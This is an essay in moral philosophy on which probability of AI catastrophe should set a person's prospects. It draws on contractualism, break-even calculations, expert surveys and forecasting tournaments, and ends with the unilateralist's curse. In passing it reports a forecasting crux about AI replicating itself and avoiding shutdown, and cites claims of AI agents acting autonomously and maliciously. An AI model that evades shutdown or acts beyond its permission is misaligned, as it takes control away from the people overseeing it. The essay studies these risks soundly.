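# Which probabilities should set a person's prospects when estimates of AI catastrophe disagree

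## A person's prospects and why the choice of probability matters

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with acts whose outcomes are uncertain. In one family of theories, the moral assessment of such an act depends on each person's prospects, meaning the act's possible outcomes for that person and their probabilities. Advanced AI is a hard case for these theories. Many researchers expect it to cure diseases and lengthen lives, and many also think it could kill everyone, but their published estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from far below 1% to above 99%. An AI project can therefore be good for a person on one researcher's estimate and bad on another's. Anyone who judges the project by people's prospects has to decide which estimate to use.

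### Justifiability to each person

Much of the philosophical work on prospects belongs to contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in the 1980s and 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject, whether or not anyone has agreed to those principles. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, expresses some regret about the theory's name because it suggests an actual or hypothetical contract, whereas the theory is based on the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles. On this view, a poll in which most people welcomed an AI project would not show that the project was justifiable to them.

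A complaint is a person's reason to object to an act. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time and do not add them up. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) recalls Scanlon's standard example, in which a worker named Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room and can be rescued only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, so the match must be interrupted however many people are watching. Roughly, the right option is the one whose strongest individual complaint is weaker than the strongest complaint against any other option.

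This is why a single person's prospects can carry so much weight in the AI case. A developer cannot answer one person's serious complaint by pointing to small gains for eight billion others, and a weak complaint does not become strong because eight billion people share it.

### Judging before or after the outcome

Jones's pain is certain, but most harms are still uncertain when someone has to decide, and contractualists disagree about how to count those. Ex ante contractualists judge an act by the prospects it gives each person before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists judge it by how people would fare in each of its possible outcomes.

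Johann Frick devised a case that separates the two, and Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, works through the numbers. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. Suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives her 8 for certain, and vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, in expectation. The same holds for every other child, so ex ante contractualists choose vaccine 2. They discount each child's complaint against it by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so the complaint is only a thousandth as strong as one against certain death. Ex post contractualists choose vaccine 1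 because they expect about a thousand children to die under vaccine 2, and they hold that a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

Scanlon defended the ex post approach in 1998 but has since moved away from it, as have most contractualists, mainly because it seems to forbid far too much. In a large city, ordinary careful driving is almost certain to kill someone eventually, and that person's complaint would outweigh everyone else's convenience.

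The ex ante approach has problems of its own, which Suikkanen (2019) sets out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. A rule that picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, against their will, might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, yet it still looks wrong. In a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, one of a hundred labourers will certainly step on a buried mine unless you remove it, and you will catch pneumonia if you do. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it, so each labourer's discounted complaint is a tenth as strong as yours. The ex ante view therefore permits you to leave the mine in place. Many people find that hard to accept, since everyone knows that somebody will be maimed. These objections have not been settled, but both depend on a feature that the risk of extinction lacks,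 as discussed below.

### A break-even probability

Take an invented person who has 40 years left to live if nobody builds advanced AI. If the project goes ahead and succeeds, better medicine gives this person 50 years. If it ends in catastrophe, the person dies at once and gets 0. Write q for the probability of catastrophe. The project then offers 50(1 − q) years in expectation, and the person's prospects are equally good with and without it when

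50(1 − q) = 40,

which gives q = 0.2. The break-even probability is 20%.

For the same person and the same technology, the value of q can determine whether the project is good or bad. At q = 0.4%, it offers 49.8 years, a gain of 9.8, and is clearly good for this person. At q = 25%, it offers 37.5 years, a loss of 2.5, and is bad.

Comparing complaints gives the same result. Catastrophe would take 40 years from this person, so the discounted complaint against the project is 40q years, which is about two months at 0.4% and ten years at 25%. If nobody built the system, the person would lose 10(1 − q) years in expectation, and the two amounts are equal at 20%. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, combines both sides in one figure by measuring a person's ex ante claim as the difference between that person's expected well-being with a policy and without it.

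For other people, the break-even probability is 1 minus the ratio of years without the project to years with its success. It is 67% for someone with 5 years left who stands to gain the same ten, and about 12% for a child with 75 years left. At a q of 15%, their interests conflict. The child would lose 2.75 expected years if the project went ahead, and the older person would lose 7.75 if it were stopped. A person whom success would not benefit at all has a break-even probability of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, that of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life but lives under a flight path. Jeb seems to have a reasonable objection to air travel even before any debris falls on him.

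The example leaves out a good deal:

- It measures the value of a life in years and counts each year equally. If extra years mattered less the more of them one had, the break-even probability would fall. With value rising as the square root of years, it would be about 11%.
- It treats success as certain if there is no catastrophe. A chance that the project simply disappoints would also lower the threshold.
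- It gives the person no concern for anyone else. A comment in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. If the world's survival mattered to this person as much as ten more years of life, the threshold would be about 17%.
- It considers one project on its own. Scanlon assesses principles rather than single acts partly because small effects from many agents can add up in one person's life. If 56 projects each carried an independent 0.4% risk, the total risk would pass 20%.

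Better medicine might also add far more than ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), also starting from 40 remaining years. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation treatments would hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The break-even probability then rises to about 97%. In a more modest variant, where success brings 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even probability is a third. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and later adds quality of life, discounting of the future and the option of waiting for safer methods to the calculation.

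The threshold therefore depends heavily on what one expects success to bring. A dispute about q changes the verdict only if the disputed values fall on both sides of the threshold. If the threshold is 97%, someone who puts q at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 25% should agree that the project improves this person's prospects. But some published estimates are above even 97%. Less generous assumptions about success lower the threshold, and many pairs of researchers will then fall on opposite sides of it.

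### Five candidates for q

Philosophers who write about prospects usually stipulate the probabilities, as in the vaccine example, where each child has a 0.1% chance of death. They sometimes specify the kind of probability they mean. Frick, as Rüger notes, means epistemic probability, which reflects what people know, while Steuwer defends a view on which objective chances take priority. Calling a probability epistemic does not settle whose knowledge counts, and for AI there are at least five probabilities to choose from.

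A person's prospects could be based on the developers' credence, which is how confident the people building the system are that it will end in catastrophe. They could also be based on the affected people's own credences, in which case two neighbours of the same age and health could have different prospects because they believe different things. Evidential probability is the degree of confidence that a given body of evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. An expert aggregate combines several experts' estimates into a single probability by a stated rule, such as taking the median. Objective chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone knows, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays within the next hour.

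Suppose the developers' credence is 0.4% and the person in the example has a credence of 25%. Frick justified vaccine 2 on the grounds that whoever chose it could tell each child, whatever happened, that they had done what was in that child's best interest given what they knew. The developers can sincerely say the same to the person, who can just as sincerely reply that the project made things worse. They agree about the years at stake and the break-even probability, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so they need a reason to use one credence rather than the other.

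### A risk that everyone shares

In the vaccine case, it is almost certain that about a thousand children will die, but we don't know which ones. Extinction, by contrast, is a common-fate risk, which means it harms either everyone exposed to it or no one. We don't know whether it will happen, but if we did, we would also know who would be harmed.

Steuwer compares two cases that show why this matters. In one, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In the other, a gas released over California has a one in forty million chance of turning toxic and killing them all. In both cases, each named resident faces the same risk and the expected number of deaths is one. The cases differ in the risk to "the Californian who ends up worst off", whoever that is. Under the wheel, that person is certain to die. Under the gas, that person's risk is one in forty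 million, the same as any named resident's. So if ex post contractualists discount complaints by the improbability of the harm, as Steuwer thinks they should, they reach the same complaints for the gas as their ex ante opponents do.

The labourers in the minefield and the victims of the medical experiments posed a problem for the ex ante view because somebody was sure to lose while others gained. When everyone shares the same fate, nobody loses while others gain. How one describes people also matters little in this case. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how one designates that person, so "Ann" and "the child for whom the vaccine fails" may have different prospects even if they are the same child. Where everyone lives or everyone dies, the risk of death is the same under either kind of description.

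One of the stronger arguments against ex ante evaluation also does not apply to common-fate risks. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. One medicine leaves both with eyesight worth 0.8. The other leaves one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine offers each child more in expectation, 0.825 against 0.8. But a benefactor who cares especially about the worse off would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would otherwise end up at 0.65, whichever child it was. Since she already knows what she would choose with full information, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue, she should choose it now. They add that the argument has no force where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, as they are in the AI example. With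 full information, one would build the system if it was going to succeed and refuse if it was going to kill everyone, so knowing in advance how one would choose does not help one decide.

AI risk does not perfectly match a pure common-fate risk. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave open who died and who survived, and even a successful project would benefit some people more than others. A shared risk can also be objectionable in ways that no individual's complaint captures. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, study the conflict between spreading risk evenly and avoiding many deaths at once. They derive conditions under which more equal and more correlated risks make a situation more catastrophic, which is relevant here because extinction risk is about as correlated as a risk can be.

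There is also a dispute about how to weigh small shared risks against certain harms to a few people. Curran describes a country of a hundred million people who each face a one in a million risk of death from a single AI catastrophe. A donor could halve that risk, which would save 50 lives in expectation, or pay for treatment that would almost certainly save ten patients. Curran argues that claims based on such tiny improvements are extremely weak from either perspective. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, disagrees about cases like this, arguing that a claim against death, however improbable the death, should be able to count alongside other claims against death, and that enough such claims can outweigh a few stronger ones. This dispute affects how much a society should spend to reduce the risk, but not whether the project is good for the person with 40 years left,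 because that person faces both the possible gain and the possible loss.

The answer to that question depends almost entirely on q, and no early cases would reveal an error in q. A health agency that underestimates a vaccine's death rate finds out from the first few thousand doses and can stop, but extinction happens at most once. If the true figure is 25% rather than 0.4%, the mistake also worsens the prospects of everyone in this person's position at the same time.

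## Published estimates of AI catastrophe and why they differ

In the break-even calculation, q is the probability that the project, if it goes ahead, kills the person within the years they would otherwise have lived. Hardly any published estimates are for that event. Some are for human extinction, while others are for a million deaths or for losing control of AI, and the time horizons run from three years to no limit. Part of the spread from below 1% to above 99% therefore comes from people answering different questions, and the rest comes from disagreement about the risk itself.

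### Figures from researchers and executives

The most discussed recent figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post. It drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, saying that Hubinger and colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). Common Dreams reported that Hubinger also said "the risk from present models is low", so the figure mainly concerns systems not yet built.

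Other researchers have since given higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records those of Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes one from Neel Nanda. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) links to the original statements of several better-known people. Many of these figures are called p(doom), shorthand for someone's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

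| Person | Estimate | Event | Horizon or condition reported | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | post on X, September 2026 |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | press report, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none | interview |
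| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | none | press report |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none | CNN, August 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | interview with Axios, 2025 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | about 20% | p(doom) | none | press reports |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | none | post on X |
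| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom) | none | online video |

Sources report some of these estimates differently. Axios gives Musk's as up to 20% and Shendruk gives it as 10–30%, while Amodei's appears both as 25% and as 10–25%. LeCun's comparison gives only an upper limit, which is itself an unknown probability. Amodei's estimate is for things going really badly, which covers a good deal besides extinction. An AI-run dictatorship would presumably count, but the person with 40 years left might still live all 40 of them under it.

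Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, warned of AI risk that month without giving a probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says "most people could die" if that happens.

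Hinton doesn't claim that the 10–20% is reliable. He told CNN that anyone who estimates probabilities like this "is really just making a wild guess" and passing on a gut feeling. LeCun also calls any such figure a wild guess, and Shendruk describes p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign".

### Surveys of experts

Surveys at least ask everyone the same questions in the same words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study for MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 826 invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other experts joined through a public form or professional networks. The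 survey had three rounds, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all of them.

The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and rated only those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", started at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, and from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, both fell to 12%. Adding the probabilities for all 24 risks would not give the total chance of catastrophe, because a single disaster could fall under several of them.

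These figures are means, and a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than colleagues who don't.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks about something much closer to extinction. According to its *FAQ*, the group wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues in 2023 and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% both for the version with no time limit and for the version limited to the next hundred years. The third version named a particular cause, humans'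 inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. A catastrophe from one cause can't be more probable than the same catastrophe from any cause, so the wording seems to have affected people's answers.

Critics of the survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is fairly good evidence against the critics' suspicion, though it can't rule out that some people stayed away because they disliked the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined for that reason. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described those results as coming soon.

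AI researchers rarely mention extinction when asked an open-ended question about their worries. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which 3,718 researchers answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk. A larger group mentioned control or alignment, and many more worried about how people use AI after its release. AI Impacts reports that the response rate was only 4%. The result is compatible with a 5% median estimate for extinction, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

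*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest survey with detailed probabilities, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the Institute's panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Institute asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

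*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a further survey of AI researchers, published in November 2026, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. We can't infer a probability from that result, because a researcher with a q of 2% might want a slowdown to get it down to 1%, while a researcher with a q of 30% might oppose one as futile.

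### Differences that come from the question

Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel varied widely with the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the same experts' median was 1% or 5%, depending on the assumed pace of progress.

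Different death thresholds also explain most of the gap between the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues found for 2030 and other forecasts for the same year. They note that earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and Saeri and colleagues used one million, so a person can accept both sets of estimates without contradiction.

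The threshold also affects what an estimate implies for a single person. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity at random gives each person a one in ten chance of dying. The 10% estimate for 2100 under rapid progress therefore implies that a person has a 1% to 10% chance of dying in such a disaster, depending on how many people it kills. A disaster with a million deaths would kill about one person in 8,000, and a financial crash large enough to meet the $100 billion threshold might kill nobody.

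Time horizons are harder to convert than they look. Suppose the risk of extinction is exactly 10% in every decade, starting now. The probability of extinction by 2100, some 7.4 decades away, is then

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%.

On that assumption, Hubinger's figure is far more pessimistic than an estimate of 20% by 2100, which works out at about 3% per decade. But the risk may not be spread evenly. If most of it falls in the few years when AI overtakes humans, someone could consistently estimate the risk at 10% by 2036 and 12% by 2100. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a rapid takeoff of this kind. In the model, the danger rises so steeply towards the end that the final rate, if it held steady, would mean about a 70% risk of catastrophe within one month.

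The same paper takes two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that differ only in the policy they assume. The group puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts at full speed, over 18 months. It puts the probability at 40% if developers must first make a documented case that each step is safe.

Such conditions matter for q, the probability of catastrophe *if the project goes ahead*. Most quoted figures for p(doom) are unconditional, so they also reflect the chance that nobody builds the technology or that governments stop it. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and that only superintelligence could cause extinction, an unconditional estimate of 5% implies an estimate of 10% given that someone builds it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters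 more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

The 0.4% and 25% in the earlier example resemble two real estimates, the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the same tournament and Amodei's 25%. The superforecasters' figure is an unconditional estimate of extinction by 2100, while Amodei's covers anything that goes really badly at any time. Amodei could agree with the superforecasters about extinction and still stand by the 25%, although nothing suggests that Amodei agrees with them.

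### Disagreement about the same question

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament removes most of these differences, since everyone forecast the same events by the same dates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the median forecast was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Shendruk adds that the median was highest, at 4.75%, among experts on general existential risk, and that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had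 resolved by mid-2025.

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and there is little sign that four years of progress have brought people's estimates closer together. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI Impacts found a median of 5% for a question with very similar wording. The two surveys are more than two years apart, but the main difference is probably in who answered. People who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of reducing it, and they then work among others who agree.

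In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposing views on AI risk work together to find out why such gaps persist. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes two groups of eleven. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of domain experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse without recovery, such as a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

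The median skeptic began with an estimate of 0.10% and the median concerned participant with 25%. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of the participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

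A gap this size can reverse a verdict. The child with 75 years left in the earlier example, who would live until about 2100, has a break-even probability of about 12%, which lies between the two medians. (The example assumes that a catastrophe comes at once. One in 2095 would cost the child far less.)

The Institute considered four explanations for the gap. It found moderate evidence against the first, that participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

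Different expectations about the near future also explained little of the disagreement. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. A positive answer would worry the skeptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while a negative answer would reassure the concerned group. Yet the Institute expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, hardly mattered to either side.

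Views about the longer term explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

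When the Institute extended the horizon to a thousand years and counted other terrible outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics spread the danger over many centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. This difference matters to someone who will be dead by 2100, because a disaster in the year 2600 has no effect on that person's prospects.

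The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview, with each group placing the burden of proof on the other. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought humanity's outlook would be grim as soon as AI became much more capable than people. It was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps. One commenter in the online discussion suggests that this willingness may have less to do with temperament than with the position being defended, because skeptics can point to a history in which nothing like this has happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why. Another notes that the concerned participants summed up their own position by saying that *survival* requires many things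 to go right.

It is uncertain how far these findings extend beyond the 22 participants. The Institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% is wider than one would expect between two typical experts. The discussions also took place in 2023, when there were few demonstrations of the kind the skeptics wanted. Scribner mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, although the International AI Safety Report concluded in 2026 that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Most of the cruxes will resolve in 2030, but if the Institute's estimate of their value is right, most of the gap will remain.

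## Using the developers' own probabilities

One option is to set q to the credence of whoever is about to run the risk. On this view, a developer may build a system if the project improves people's prospects given the probability of catastrophe the developer sincerely believes. The person with 40 years left has a break-even probability of 20%, so for that person, a developer who believes the probability is 0.4% may go ahead and one who believes it is 25% may not, even if they are building identical systems.

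The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three senses of "wrong" that help classify this view, as *Not knowing everything that matters* explains in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if an agent who knew all the morally relevant facts would be acting wrongly, in the ordinary sense, by doing it. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts would, if true, make it wrong. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if the beliefs that the available evidence gives the agent decisive reasons to hold would, if true, make it wrong. Parfit recommended using all three senses because people who confuse them "may needlessly disagree".

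Suppose a developer believes the risk is 0.4%, the evidence supports 25%, and the finished system happens to harm nobody. Building it was wrong in the evidence-relative sense, because a 25% risk is above the person's threshold. It was not wrong in the belief-relative sense, because 0.4% is below the threshold, or in the fact-relative sense, because the person gained ten years. Using the developers' own probabilities means letting the belief-relative sense settle whether they may build.

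### The case for using belief

People can act only on what they believe. A developer can't look up whether the system will kill everyone, and one who has misread the evidence can't simply switch to the probabilities it supports, because any attempt to follow the evidence depends on the developer's own reading of it. A principle that requires people to act on probabilities they don't hold therefore seems to give them no usable advice.

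Blame also tends to depend on what a person believed. We blame a nurse who injects a patient with harmless saline believing it is poison, but not one who harms a patient because the manufacturer mislabelled a vial.

But these points are about the agent, and a prospect is supposed to describe what an act does to somebody else. A speed limit is usable advice even though a driver with a faulty speedometer will sometimes break it without knowing. A nurse who misreads a clear label at the end of a twenty-hour shift may deserve little blame, but the patient still has a complaint about the injection, which the nurse's confidence did not make safer. Using the developers' own probabilities also gives an awkward result when developers work together. If two developers with credences in catastrophe of 0.4% and 25% jointly launch one system, the person exposed to it has two different prospects from a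 single act.

### Clifford's shipowner

In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He suspects he should have it overhauled, at great expense. Before it sails, he talks himself out of these doubts and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks, and the people on board drown.

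Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. In a passage reprinted in The Marginalian (2017), Clifford argues that sincerity doesn't excuse the shipowner, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. So the verdict isn't fact-relative, and it can't be belief-relative at the time the ship sailed, because by then the shipowner had no doubts left.

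A defender of the belief-relative view can reply that the shipowner acted wrongly earlier, when he began suppressing his doubts. He still had the doubts then and could see that suppressing them made him more likely to send out an unsafe ship, so doing it was wrong given his beliefs at the time. This handles Clifford's case, since Clifford insists that the man worked himself into his belief "knowingly and willingly". But it still implies that sending the ship out was permissible, which is what the emigrants would complain about. The reply also fails for a second shipowner who grew up among optimistic shipowners and has never thought to worry about old timbers. His passengers are in just as much danger, and there is no earlier act of self-deception to condemn.

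Commercial pressure could produce either kind of shipowner in the AI industry. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, named such pressure as one reason companies keep pushing ahead. Marks, who was speaking in a personal capacity, also said that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction". Developers who say this are more like a shipowner who announces that the ship may sink and sends it out anyway than one who has suppressed his doubts. On the belief-relative view, their conduct can be wrong if the risk they believe in is high enough, but a developer who has lost the same doubts for bad reasons is judged more leniently. A company could even make a project permissible on this view by changing its mind about the danger, without making the system any safer.

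### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer tries to estimate the risk honestly and without self-deception, the view still has a problem when there are several developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any one of several agents can carry out a project that affects everyone, and each acts on independent judgement, the most optimistic agent decides for all of them. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

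Take an invented case in which the risk of a project is above break-even, so that it makes people's prospects worse. Five developers could each build it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. All five hold back with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so the probability that at least one proceeds is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

With twenty developers it would be 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues model how likely each agent is to make such a mistake. Let V be the true value of the project, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. An agent wrongly approves a harmful project when the error is larger than −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard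 deviation of 1, and V is −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly approving the project, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

Nobody in the model is greedy, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Any developer who launches sincerely believes that the project is good for people. The belief-relative view therefore gives no grounds for objecting to any launch in the five-developer case, although each one worsens people's prospects.

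Real developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent. If their errors always coincided, the 41% would fall to 10%. Shared optimism raises the figure because it makes each developer more likely to misjudge the project. If each of the five had a 30% chance of misjudging it, and the errors were otherwise independent, the figure would be 83%.

The curse can still apply to AI even though several companies are building frontier systems, because some of the selection happened before those companies existed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents lack the means to undertake a project only because they judged it a bad idea years earlier. Researchers who thought superintelligence too dangerous to build had a reason not to found a company to build it, so agreement among the people who did is weaker evidence than it looks.

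A sufficiently careful developer could correct for all this. In the five-developer case, suppose the project had a 50% chance of being acceptable before anyone studied it, and each developer also has a 90% chance of recognising an acceptable project. A developer who judges it acceptable, and knows nothing of the others, should be 90% confident. But this developer's choice makes a difference only if the other four decline, and if they do, the probability that the project is acceptable is about 0.14%. If everyone held back for this reason, nobody would build even a good project, so Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold that all the agents should adopt together. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1, which is one standard deviation of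 the error.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people can reason this way in practice, and offer a simpler norm, "comply in action, defy in thought". Developers keep their own opinions but act on a group decision, such as a majority vote. In the five-developer case, the vote goes wrong only if at least three developers err, which has a probability of under 1%. The norm works because no single developer's credence settles the decision. Who should vote is a further question, and Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the project would affect.

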